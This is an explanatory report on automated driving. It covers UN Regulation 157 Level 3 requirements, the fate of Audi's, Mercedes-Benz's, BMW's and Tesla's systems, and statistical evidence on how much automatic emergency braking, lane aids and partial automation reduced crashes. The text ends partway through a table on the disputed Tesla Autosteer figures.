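If a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h moves in front of the car when the car is travelling at 60 km/h, the closing speed is 5.6 m/s and the limit is 0.81 seconds before collision, or a gap of about 4.5 metres. To avoid a collision at that distance, the car has to react within 0.35 seconds and then brake at 6 m/s². The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Where the regulation gives no figure, the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

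The system must also detect when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. A motorway exit is predictable, so the car must prompt the driver to take over early enough that it could still stop before the exit if the driver didn't respond. Roadworks, bad weather and missing lane lines can be unexpected, and the car must then prompt the driver as soon as it detects them.

A fault must not leave the car without steering or brakes while the driver is looking elsewhere. Mercedes-Benz therefore gave its later Level 3 system backups for the steering, brakes, power supply and some of the sensors, according to *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*, an article on the Czech car site Auto.cz.

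Drivers of a Level 3 car may look away, but they must stay in the seat, wear a seat belt and be able to respond. The car has to detect at least two signs that the driver can respond, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it gives a warning, and within 15 seconds it prompts the driver to take over. Someone who falls asleep could travel for 55 seconds, or more than 900 metres at 60 km/h, before the car begins to stop. For Level 2 systems, Regulation 171 allows only 18 seconds with the driver's eyes off the road. A Level 3 car can wait longer because the driver doesn't have to spot hazards.

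Regulation 157 also guards against drivers cancelling automatic steering by accident, as some Tesla drivers apparently did before they crashed. A light touch on the wheel must not switch the system off. When the driver does switch it off, the car may not automatically continue with speed control alone.

### A takeover at two speeds

When a Level 3 car signals its driver to take over, it has to keep driving in the meantime. The request begins with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and any film playing on the car's own screen stops. Within four seconds the warning must become stronger and include something the driver can feel. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop, unless a severe fault forces it to act sooner. It then switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill in its lane, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

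The table shows the shortest version of this sequence at 60 km/h, and what the same timing would mean at 130 km/h.

| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Further distance to stop at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total distance, rounded | 200 m | 520 m |
| Time from request to standstill | 14 s | 19 s |

At 60 km/h the sequence fits within the 250-metre range of the Audi A8's radar, but at 130 km/h it takes twice that distance, so a car at that speed would need a map to locate an exit in time.

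The system can't give a driver ten seconds' notice of a stopped lorry that the sensors first detect 100 metres ahead. At 130 km/h the car would reach it in less than three seconds, so the system has to brake without waiting for the driver. Regulation 157 requires a forward sensor range of at least 46 metres. Stopping from 60 km/h takes 28 metres at 5 m/s², the hardest braking that the regulation doesn't class as an emergency. This leaves 18 metres, or about 1.1 seconds, to detect the obstacle and respond. To allow the same 1.1 seconds at 130 km/h, the sensors would need a range of about 170 metres. At that distance, the radars of the period often couldn't tell which lane an object was in.

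Traffic jams were also a safer place to start because a crash at 130 km/h involves 4.7 times as much energy as one at 60 km/h. A car that stops in its lane is mostly a nuisance in a jam, but on a fast motorway, drivers behind would come upon it at 130 km/h.

### Audi's Traffic Jam Pilot

Audi presented its system, Traffic Jam Pilot, with the new A8 in July 2017, as Jenkins (2017) reported in *Audi's New Self-Driving A8 Is Perfect for Dealing With Traffic Jams*. Audi designed it for speeds of up to 60 km/h on motorways with separated directions of traffic. The driver would have been free to read or watch a film, though a camera would have checked that they were awake.

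Germany had just passed a law that let drivers hand over full control to an automated system and turn away from the road, according to Autovista24's *Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy* (2020). The law covered only what drivers could do, but Audi also needed approval for the car, and there was no procedure for approving a Level 3 system. The UN's steering rules were written on the assumption that the driver was holding the wheel. Audi therefore sold the A8 with the function switched off and promised to enable it wherever that became legal, according to SlashGear's *Audi Abandons Self-Driving Plans For Current Flagship*.

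Audi gave up on Level 3 autonomy for the A8 in April 2020. Its head of technical development, Hans-Joachim Rothenpieler, said it was impossible to get approval for such a function "anywhere in the world in a series production car", according to Automotive News Europe's *Audi quits bid to give A8 Level 3 autonomy* (2020). Audi didn't expect to make the system comply in time for the A8's facelift the following year. Less than two months later the UN adopted Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021.

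The regulatory obstacle was real, though it suited Audi to blame the regulators. BASt, the German road research institute, also considers that the 2020 regulation first made approval possible. In its statement to Autovista24, Audi gave other reasons for stopping as well: development costs, the number of buyers likely to order the system, and the difficulty of reconciling its test findings with legal requirements.

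Audi's lawyers were worried about liability too, according to Automotive News Europe's sources. The company would be responsible for a crash while the system was driving, even if the owner had neglected to service the car. Volvo's chief executive considered Level 3 unsafe and planned to skip it. An earlier regulation might have put Traffic Jam Pilot on German roads, but it would not have removed these concerns.

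### The first Level 3 cars, and what became of them

In 2021 Honda began leasing cars in Japan with a system that let drivers take their eyes off the road in certain conditions. According to Freethink's *The rise of the semi-autonomous car*, no country had permitted this before. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that in December 2021 Mercedes-Benz became the first carmaker to meet the international requirements for Level 3, and that it offered its system, Drive Pilot, in Germany from May 2022. In 2023 Nevada allowed Drive Pilot in daylight at speeds below 40 mph (64 km/h). BMW introduced its own system, Personal Pilot L3, in Germany in 2024.

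The UN soon allowed more than these cars could do. In June 2022 it adopted an amendment that raised the speed limit to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). But S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) explains that each country also had to add the change to its own law, and only a few did, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic. Britain reviews each approved model separately and asks for evidence that it can follow British traffic rules, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. Drive Pilot eventually reached 95 km/h, but only in Germany, according to Carscoops.

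By late 2026 both German companies had stopped offering Level 3. Mercedes-Benz left it out of the updated S-Class and EQS, and BMW dropped it from the updated 7 Series. BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, said too few customers were buying it, according to BMWBlog's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). The option cost about €6,000 and worked only at up to 60 km/h on approved stretches of German motorway. Someone who spent 30 hours a year in traffic jams where it worked and kept the car for five years would have paid €40 for each hour they didn't have to watch the road. BMW's Level 2 motorway system let drivers travel hands-free at up to 130 km/h, but they had to keep watching the road.

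Mercedes-Benz's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded that the company had been too early. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reported that the company would now skip Level 3 and aim for Level 4 after 2030. This seems to overstate the change, because WardsAuto and Auto.cz report that Mercedes-Benz is also developing a Level 3 system for speeds of about 130 km/h, though the company hasn't given a date. BMW is still working on Level 3 too, and Post expects China to lead Level 3 development.

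### Tesla's promise

In October 2016 Tesla stated that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. It planned to improve the software through over-the-air updates until the driver was no longer needed, rather than begin with a limited setting such as traffic jams.

In October 2020 Tesla released a test version of its Full Self-Driving software to a limited number of owners, who had to supervise it at all times. The software later steered on city streets as well as motorways. It could handle far more driving than Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, but it is still Level 2. Tesla has since renamed it Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

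The hardware was also inadequate. According to Stumpf, in *One Owner Just Did What Tesla Couldn't*, Tesla sold millions of cars between 2019 and 2023 with a computer, Hardware 3, that it described as capable of full self-driving, and later admitted that it wasn't. As of August 2026, Tesla had given the owners of these cars a "Lite" version of the software but no hardware upgrade, and had said that refitting the cars would require a series of small factories. Older cars that later received Hardware 3 had the same limit.

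A Polish owner, Mike Gapinski, did the upgrade himself by putting the computer from a newer Model Y and some newer cameras into his 2022 Model 3, reusing the existing camera wiring. The car ran, although he still had some fault codes to clear. An upgrade is therefore technically possible, but one skilled owner's success is not enough to estimate what it would cost Tesla to do the same for millions of cars.

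A shareholder question about Hardware 3 upgrades was among the five most popular for Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, but the company skipped it, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

Tesla then aimed to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, more than ten years after its original statement. Even then, it would work only in cars that owners added to Tesla's small robotaxi fleet, which is confined to set areas, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026). Model Ys would be first, according to Mehrotra's *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (2026). So by late 2026, no buyer of a Tesla built from 2016 to 2020 had received software that let them stop supervising.

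### Fog, dust and low sun

A car that drives without supervision has to detect when its view of the road is poor. The US safety regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating whether Tesla's software does this. It opened the case in October 2024 after four reports of crashes in conditions such as fog, sun glare and airborne dust. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation covers 3.2 million cars, nearly every Tesla built since 2016, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

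By then NHTSA was examining nine crashes. It found that Tesla's software had not detected poor visibility and had alerted the driver only just before impact. In several cases the software had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, whereas other companies' automated cars also use radar or lidar (Associated Press, 2026).

These failures bear directly on whether the cars could do without supervision, because the system didn't detect that it was outside the conditions it was designed for. Regulation 157 gives a Level 3 driver at least ten seconds to take over when the car requests it, but the car can't make that request if it doesn't detect that its cameras' view is poor.

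Tesla told NHTSA that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes. That leaves six, and NHTSA found failures both before and after software updates. Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars give little indication of how often the software fails in fog, especially since Tesla has acknowledged that it may have reported too few because of gaps in its data. NHTSA could still close the case without finding a defect. It is separately investigating Teslas that ran red lights while using the same software.

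## Did automatic braking and lane-keeping aids prevent crashes?

Cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as similar cars without it. Lane aids prevented far fewer crashes, and researchers disagree about how many. Researchers could not randomly assign drivers to cars with and without AEB. In the early years many buyers paid extra for it, and they may have been more careful drivers to begin with.

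### Measuring the effect without an experiment

One method compares cars of the same model with and without the feature, counting crashes per insured vehicle year (one car insured for one year). If 1,000 cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) run into the vehicle ahead five times in a year, and 1,000 without it do so ten times, the rate is 50% lower with AEB. Both groups have the same brakes and nearly the same weight, but their drivers may differ. A car that covers 5,000 km in the year also counts as much as one that covers 50,000 km.

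Researchers can also count insurance claims. Insurers hear about many small crashes that the police never record, but a claim often doesn't show how the crash happened, so researchers can't always separate the crashes AEB is meant to prevent from the rest. If rear-end crashes cause 40% of claims and AEB prevents half of those crashes, total claims fall by only 20%.

Induced exposure uses the crashes themselves to estimate how much each group drives. Researchers count the crashes that AEB should prevent, in which the car strikes the vehicle ahead. They also count control crashes, in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. A car that spends more time in traffic will have more of both. Suppose cars with AEB have 60 striking crashes and 200 control crashes, and cars without it have 120 and 200:

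(60 / 200) / (120 / 200) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

reduction = 1 − 0.5 = 50%

If the cars with AEB had driven twice as far, they would have had about 120 striking crashes and 400 control crashes, and the estimate would be the same. But the method assumes that AEB does not affect how often other drivers hit the car from behind, and that control crashes reflect the kind of driving in which AEB matters.

### Rear-end crashes

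Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared crash rates per insured vehicle year in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014. For most makes, she compared cars with the optional equipment to cars of the same model without it. Volvo's low-speed autonomous emergency braking was standard, so she compared those Volvos with other makers' luxury cars, whose owners may have driven differently.

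Fildes and colleagues (2015) pooled data from several countries in *Effectiveness of low speed autonomous emergency braking in real-world rear-end crashes*. Leslie and colleagues (2021), at the University of Michigan, used induced exposure to study General Motors cars from model years 2013 to 2017 in *Field effectiveness of General Motors advanced driver assistance and headlighting systems*.

The largest body of data belongs to PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA share records and the non-profit MITRE Corporation analyses them. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles from nine companies, including General Motors, Ford, Toyota and Honda, but not Tesla, Volvo or any German maker. MITRE matched these vehicles to police reports from 16 states and used induced exposure.

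The table shows how much less often cars with each kind of equipment struck the vehicle ahead.

| Study | Warning alone | Low-speed AEB | Warning with AEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fildes and colleagues | – | 38% | – |
| Cicchino | 27% | 43% | 50% |
| Leslie and colleagues | 21% | – | 46% |
| PARTS, 2015–2017 cars | – | – | 46% |
| PARTS, 2021–2023 cars | – | – | 52% |

The estimate by Fildes and colleagues has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 18% to 53%, which includes Cicchino's estimate of 43%. Across all its cars, PARTS estimated a 49% reduction, with an interval of 48% to 50%.

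Cicchino and PARTS reach similar results by methods with different weaknesses, which makes the finding more persuasive than either result alone. Cicchino's rates don't depend on control crashes, and the induced exposure method in PARTS largely corrects for differences in distance driven. A warning alone prevented roughly half as many crashes as a warning with automatic emergency braking (AEB), which suggests that many drivers missed the warning or braked too late or too gently.

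Newer AEB worked better, preventing about 52 of every 100 striking crashes that 2021–2023 cars would otherwise have had, compared with about 46 of every 100 for 2015–2017 cars. The newer figure is less certain because almost every new car had AEB by then, so few without it were left for comparison, and because newer cars tend to crash less for other reasons too. PARTS estimated that tendency from the 2015–2019 model years, assumed it continued, and subtracted it. The 2015–2017 figure doesn't depend on this assumption.

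### How much the statistical adjustment matters

PARTS also adjusted all its estimates for the driver's age and sex, the weather, the speed limit, the type and age of the car, and several other factors. Readers can calculate the unadjusted results from the counts it published.

| Equipment | Crashes it should prevent | Reduction from the raw counts | Reduction after adjustment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
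| AEB | Striking the vehicle ahead | 58% | 49% | 48% to 50% |
| Pedestrian AEB | Injuring a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 26% | 9% | 3% to 14% |
| Lane departure warning only | Leaving the road | 8% | 2% | −1% to 5% |
| Warning and lane departure prevention | Leaving the road | 32% | 5% | 3% to 8% |
| Warning, prevention and lane centring | Leaving the road | 40% | 4% | 1% to 8% |

Most of the raw difference for AEB remains after adjustment, but nearly all of it disappears for lane aids that steer. Cars with lane departure prevention left the road much less often, mainly because of differences in the cars, the drivers and the places they drove. A small error in the adjustment would barely change the result for AEB, but it could double the estimate for a lane aid or reduce it to nothing. The intervals cover only chance variation, so they don't allow for such errors.

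### Injuries

AEB can reduce injuries even when it fails to prevent a crash. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) sorted the same kind of crashes by the worst injury police recorded.

| Worst injury in the crash | Reduction with AEB | 95% interval | 2015–2017 cars | 2021–2023 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, or none | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% | 45.5% | 51.6% |
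| Minor to fatal | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% | 49.1% | 58.5% |
| Serious or fatal | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% | 36.1% | 44.3% |

Injury crashes fell more than crashes in general, as one would expect if AEB also made some crashes milder. PARTS couldn't tell how many crashes AEB prevented and how many it only made milder.

Serious and fatal rear-end crashes fell less, by about 40%, which is still a large benefit. PARTS suggests that many of these crashes involve high speeds or drunk drivers, which AEB wasn't designed to handle. There were also far fewer of them to study, with 1,064 among cars with AEB, and too few deaths to study separately.

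The police judged the injuries at the scene, and their judgement can differ from a doctor's. Police and insurance records can also differ on injuries. The Day's *Front crash prevention cuts down on rear-ending accidents, IIHS finds* reported early results in which collision warning alone cut injury crashes by only 6%, which could have been chance. Cicchino was surprised, because insurance data had shown large falls in injury claims. Her published estimate was a 20% cut.

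### Did other drivers hit these cars from behind?

A car that brakes hard by itself may surprise the driver following it. Cicchino found that cars with both a warning and AEB were hit from behind 20% more often than the same models without them. Cars with only a warning were hit from behind 13% less often, and cars with low-speed AEB 12% less often.

The 20% rise is hard to explain by automatic braking alone, since low-speed AEB also brakes by itself. It is unclear whether the rise is real, and differences in where and how far the owners drove may explain part of it.

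An increased chance of being hit from behind would reduce the overall benefit of automatic braking. Suppose every car had a system that halved its chance of striking the vehicle ahead but raised its chance of being hit from behind by 20%. If the two effects multiply, 60% of rear-end crashes would remain (0.5 × 1.2), so the reduction would be 40% instead of 50%.

It would also distort induced exposure, because that method uses hits from behind as its control crashes. In the earlier example, 200 control crashes would become 240, the ratio would fall to (60/240)/(120/200), or 0.42, and the method would show a 58% reduction instead of the true 50%. If control crashes had also risen by 20% among the PARTS cars, their true reduction would be about 39% instead of 49%. PARTS acknowledges that its control crashes may be imperfect. But Cicchino's 50% reduction doesn't depend on them, so AEB clearly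 prevented many crashes.

### Where automatic braking did less

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) of this period was weakest when a car approached a stationary vehicle at high speed, because designers limited when it would brake for stationary vehicles. Crash statistics show this weakness only indirectly, since police reports usually give the speed limit and not the car's speed. PARTS even found that AEB was less effective on roads with lower speed limits.

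A road's speed limit can be a misleading guide to how fast cars are moving when they crash. Volvo's low-speed AEB worked only up to 19 mph (31 km/h), but it reduced rear-end crashes most, by 54%, on roads with limits of 40 to 45 mph, according to IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes*. This is probably because many rear-end crashes on those roads happen in queues and at traffic lights, where cars are moving slowly.

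According to PARTS, AEB was also less effective in rain, on wet roads, in the dark and on bends, where sensors have a poorer view or tyres have less grip. Its effectiveness fell by about four percentage points for every extra 1,000 pounds (454 kg) of vehicle weight. Pickups still benefited. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash rates for pickups, but few are equipped* reports a 43% lower rate of rear-end crashes for pickups with AEB.

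The type of vehicle ahead also mattered. Cicchino and Kidd (2024), in *Are front crash prevention systems less effective at preventing rear-end crashes*, examined more than 160,000 crashes and found that warning and AEB reduced crashes into other passenger vehicles by 53%, but into lorries by only 38% and into motorcycles by 41%. The striking cars were from model years 2016 to 2020, according to IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention*. Software trained mainly on the backs of cars could be worse at detecting a high trailer or a narrow motorcycle.

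All these figures are for rear-end crashes. They don't show that AEB prevented crashes with crossing traffic, and there is little reason to expect that it did, since early AEB wasn't designed to. A driver who hears that AEB "halves crashes" could easily expect too much of it at a junction.

### Pedestrians and darkness

Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, found that cars with pedestrian AEB hit pedestrians about 27% less often than cars without it. She found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads in the dark, on roads with limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. The result on unlit roads is especially serious because most pedestrian deaths in the United States happen after dark.

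The PARTS estimate of 9% is much lower, and the top of its interval is only 14%. The two studies covered different cars and made different adjustments, and the raw counts show that adjustment has a large effect on this result. It is safer to conclude that pedestrian AEB prevented some crashes than to rely on either number.

PARTS didn't find that darkness changed the effect, but this is weak evidence against Cicchino's result. Only about 4,200 of the crashes involved cars with pedestrian AEB, so once they were divided by lighting, PARTS could have detected only a large difference.

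### Why lane aids prevented fewer crashes

Lane aids have produced less consistent results than AEB. *Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates* (Cicchino, 2018) found that cars with a warning had 11% fewer single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes of the kind that typically follow a drift out of the lane. Leslie and colleagues found a 20% reduction for General Motors cars that also had lane departure prevention. PARTS estimated reductions of between 2% and 5% in crashes where the car left the road.

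The studies counted different types of crashes. PARTS left out sideswipes and head-on crashes because police reports often don't show which vehicle left its lane. Its control crashes, in which a car was hit from behind, are also a poor comparison for judging lane aids. Cars tend to run off the road in rural areas with high speed limits, while rear impacts are more common in traffic. If owners of cars with lane aids drive more in towns, their cars will be hit from behind more often and run off the road less, so the aids will seem to work even if they do nothing.

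Lane aids should also have a smaller true effect than AEB, because drivers switch them off more often. They may do so because they hear an alert each time they cross a line on purpose without signalling. PARTS had data only on the equipment each car left the factory with, not on whether it was switched on, so its estimates understate what a lane aid can do when on.

A lane aid also needs to detect the edge of the lane. Lane markings may be worn or missing on rural roads, and snow can cover them. Many lane aids also don't operate at low speeds. AEB has to recognise the vehicle ahead, but it doesn't need lane markings.

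How well these aids work also depends on the driver's state. If the driver has fallen asleep, AEB can stop the car, which ends the danger ahead. A lane aid steers the car back into its lane, but the car soon drifts again because the driver is still asleep. The aid may need to intervene every few seconds until the driver wakes or the car meets a bend too sharp for a brief correction.

The evidence for lane aids is somewhat better for severe crashes. PARTS found that cars with warning, prevention and lane centring had 11% fewer road-departure crashes with injuries, with an interval of 5% to 16%. For serious and fatal crashes the reduction was 12%, but the interval was wider, at 1% to 21%. It is also unclear which of the three aids produced these reductions. Cars with all three did worst on roads with limits of 65 mph or more, where lane centring should be most useful, and PARTS had no firm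 explanation for this.

Blind-spot warning alerts a driver to a vehicle in the next lane. In another study from 2018, Cicchino found 14% fewer lane-change crashes among cars that had it. Leslie and colleagues found 26% fewer with General Motors' longer-range version, which also detects vehicles approaching quickly from behind. Blind-spot warnings may have worked better than most lane departure warnings because they come when the driver is already planning to steer and can simply wait.

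### From an option to standard equipment

Cicchino estimated that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) might have prevented almost a million rear-end crashes reported to US police in 2014 if every car had had both, but fitting AEB to every car took much longer than inventing it.

Euro NCAP began to count AEB in its safety ratings in 2014, which made it harder for cars without it to earn five stars. The European Union made AEB compulsory for new types of car from July 2022 and for all new cars from July 2024. Requirements to brake for pedestrians and cyclists apply from two years after each of those dates. The same law requires an emergency lane-keeping system.

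In the United States, 20 carmakers voluntarily committed in 2016 to fitting AEB as standard to nearly all their lighter vehicles by September 2022 and to heavier ones by 2025. Ford Authority's *Automatic Emergency Braking Has Cut Rear-End Crashes In Half* (2025) reported that they had met the goal. Many American cars built by 2020 therefore have AEB, though no law required it, while others of the same age do not.

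A car could have AEB that did not work very well. For years IIHS tested these systems at only 12 and 25 mph, to encourage carmakers to adopt them. IIHS researcher David Kidd later found that 3% of police-reported rear-end crashes happened on roads with speed limits that low. Tests at 35 to 45 mph would be relevant to more than ten times as many of these crashes.

In 2024, NHTSA set a much higher standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. It requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The cars must also brake automatically for a vehicle at up to 90 mph and for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph, and detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

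The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked a federal court to review the rule in January 2025. It considers the 62 mph requirement unrealistic, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*. A car travelling at that speed must start braking hard about 1.7 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle, when the driver could still swerve. Carmakers would therefore have to make AEB brake more readily than early systems did, and would need better sensors to keep it from braking unnecessarily.

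The court case has been on hold since February 2025. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. The change was still a proposal, although FenderBender's headline, *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, presents it as settled.

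NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". The agency feared that some cars would fail the standard and that their makers could not legally sell them, according to its notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*. Safety campaigners called the delay unnecessary. CollisionWeek reports that in NHTSA's preliminary tests, AEB in cars from the 2025 model year struggled at high speeds and in low light, which supports the claim that the standard is demanding. Older AEB was also weakest in those conditions, and the standard will not improve it because it applies only to new cars.

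## Did partial automation prevent crashes?

Nobody has convincingly shown that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that automatic emergency braking (AEB) and lane aids in the same cars were already preventing. Nor has anyone shown that it raised the overall number of crashes. The most quoted figure in its favour, a 40% fall in Tesla crashes, came from a calculation that left out a large part of the mileage. Tesla's own crash statistics mostly reflect the use of Autopilot on motorways.

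### Longer gaps and less attention

There are good reasons to expect partial automation to prevent crashes. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) lists simulator and road studies in which drivers using adaptive cruise control kept longer gaps from the car ahead, braked harshly less often and changed lanes less. In one, LeBlanc and colleagues (2023) found that Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving manually under similar conditions. When NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track in 2016, adaptive cruise control generally slowed them enough to avoid a rear-end crash before automatic emergency braking was needed.

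Lane centring could help in a similar way, because holding the car in the middle of the lane might prevent it from drifting at all. A lane aid that acts only once the car drifts over the line has little time to correct it if there is a barrier just beyond.

The main argument against a benefit is that drivers pay less attention when they use partial automation. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind avoids a collision only if its time gap is at least as long as its delay in braking. A driver who leaves 1.2 seconds and reacts in one second narrowly avoids a crash. With partial automation, the gap might be 1.8 seconds and the car will usually brake by itself, but if it fails to detect the vehicle ahead, a driver who was looking at a phone and takes 2.2 seconds to react will hit it. Partial automation also relies on much the same sensors as AEB, so both may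 fail in the same situations.

Lennox, Scully and colleagues (2024), who work for the consultancy Exponent, consider the evidence on attention too mixed to predict crashes. In *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology*, they cite studies in which drivers looked away no more than usual or chose quiet moments for other tasks. They are right that only crash data can show whether partial automation prevented crashes.

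However, any effect on total crashes would be small. According to Cicchino, only 6% of crashes reported to US police in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintended lane departures on interstate motorways. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate driving, and it prevented every such crash while it was on, total crashes would fall by 3%. AEB and lane aids would already have prevented some of those crashes.

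### What insurers saw

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, collects claims from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. In 2021 it compared claims for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, and for BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, by the equipment each car had.

According to IIHS (2024), Rogues with collision warning and AEB had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, the kind made when a driver hits the car ahead. Adding adaptive cruise control or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. BMWs with collision warning and AEB had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding Driving Assistant Plus, BMW's partial automation system, brought no significant further reduction.

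The 25% may not be due to cruise control. Cicchino found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had a better version of automatic emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar. On some models the radar-only version worked only up to 35 mph (56 km/h), while the one with a camera worked at any speed.

HLDI could not tell where a crash happened or whether partial automation was on, so claims for low-speed bumps in car parks and elsewhere could easily have masked a modest benefit on motorways.

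### Fewer crashes on the wrong roads

Cicchino therefore looked for a benefit where one was most likely. She used police reports from 17 states for 2013 to 2022 to find crashes in which a Rogue hit the vehicle ahead, or a Rogue or BMW drifted out of its lane. She left out BMW's rear-end crashes because of the difference in AEB. She then compared crashes per mile on motorways, where people mostly use partial automation, with those on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where they rarely do. She adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the state and the model year.

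The table shows how crash rates for cars with partial automation differed from those for cars with only the matching crash-avoidance feature. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Cars and crashes | Motorways | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue, hitting the vehicle ahead | 26% lower (0% to 45% lower) | 43% lower (20% to 59% lower) |
| Rogue, drifting out of the lane | 25% lower (0% to 44% lower) | 31% lower (7% to 49% lower) |
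| BMW, drifting out of the lane | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | No significant difference |

Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways, but the difference was at least as large on slow roads. The system is usually off on those roads, and below 37 mph its lane centring works only when the car is following another vehicle, so any benefit from it should be smaller there. Something else about these Rogues or their owners must explain at least part of the difference.

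Headlights are one possible explanation. Rogues of those years came with headlights that IIHS rated poor unless the buyer chose a premium package, and those with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones. This fits Cicchino's raw figures for drifting out of the lane on motorways, where the rate was 41% lower with ProPILOT Assist in the dark but only 12% lower in daylight. Yet other IIHS research found that better headlights reduced single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%. Headlights should also matter less in rear-end crashes, because drivers can see the tail lights ahead. The people who paid extra for ProPILOT Assist may also have been more careful drivers.

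One way to allow for such differences is to treat the slow roads as a measure of them. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 57% as many rear-end crashes per mile there as Rogues with AEB alone, and 74% as many on motorways:

0.74 / 0.57 = 1.30

By this estimate, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist crashed 30% more often on motorways than expected from their record on slow roads. But this is poor evidence of harm, because only 73 of the motorway crashes involved these cars, and chance alone could explain the difference.

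Cicchino also knew only the cars' total mileage, not how much of it was on motorways. Suppose owners with ProPILOT Assist drove 40% of their miles on motorways and the others drove 30%. Their rear-end crash rate would then be nearly 45% lower per motorway mile. It would be about a third lower per mile on other roads, which the mix of roads would not explain. Repeating the calculation with these figures gives 17% fewer crashes with the system instead of 30% more. The study's data aren't enough to tell which result is right.

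Another unknown is how often drivers used the systems. Cicchino cites a trial in which drivers had Volvo's Pilot Assist on for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If drivers use a system for 20% of the distance, crashes fall by only 10% if it halves the crash rate while it is on, and rise by 10% if it raises the rate by half. Both results fit within the interval for BMW.

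The method did detect a benefit from collision warning and AEB, which are nearly always on. Rogues with both features hit the vehicle ahead 49% less often on motorways than those without, almost exactly the reduction larger studies had found. IIHS's president, David Harkey, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That fits the evidence for these early systems, although the evidence doesn't rule out a safety benefit, and newer systems may do better.

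### The disputed 40%

When NHTSA closed its investigation of the fatal crash at Williston in January 2017, it reported that the crash rate of Teslas "dropped by almost 40 percent" after the cars received Autosteer. It had compared airbag deployments per mile in 43,781 Teslas before and after the change. According to Electrek, NHTSA's chart showed 1.3 crashes per million miles before Autosteer and 0.8 after.

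A footnote explained that the rates covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on, but accounts of the finding soon left this out. After the Mountain View crash in March 2018, Tesla said the government had found that the first version of Autopilot reduced crashes by as much as 40%. NHTSA contradicted this in May, calling its work a "cursory comparison" and saying it "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" (Insurance Journal, 2018). The agency had only wanted to know whether crashes had become more frequent, because an increase might have called for further investigation.

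By then Quality Control Systems Corp., a small data-analysis company in Maryland, had asked for the data. NHTSA refused because it thought publication would harm Tesla competitively, and released the data only after the company sued. The company's *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) shows that the data had a serious gap, because for most of the cars Tesla had not supplied the exact mileage at which Autosteer was installed.

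| Mileage reading around the installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles before | Airbag crashes after | Miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
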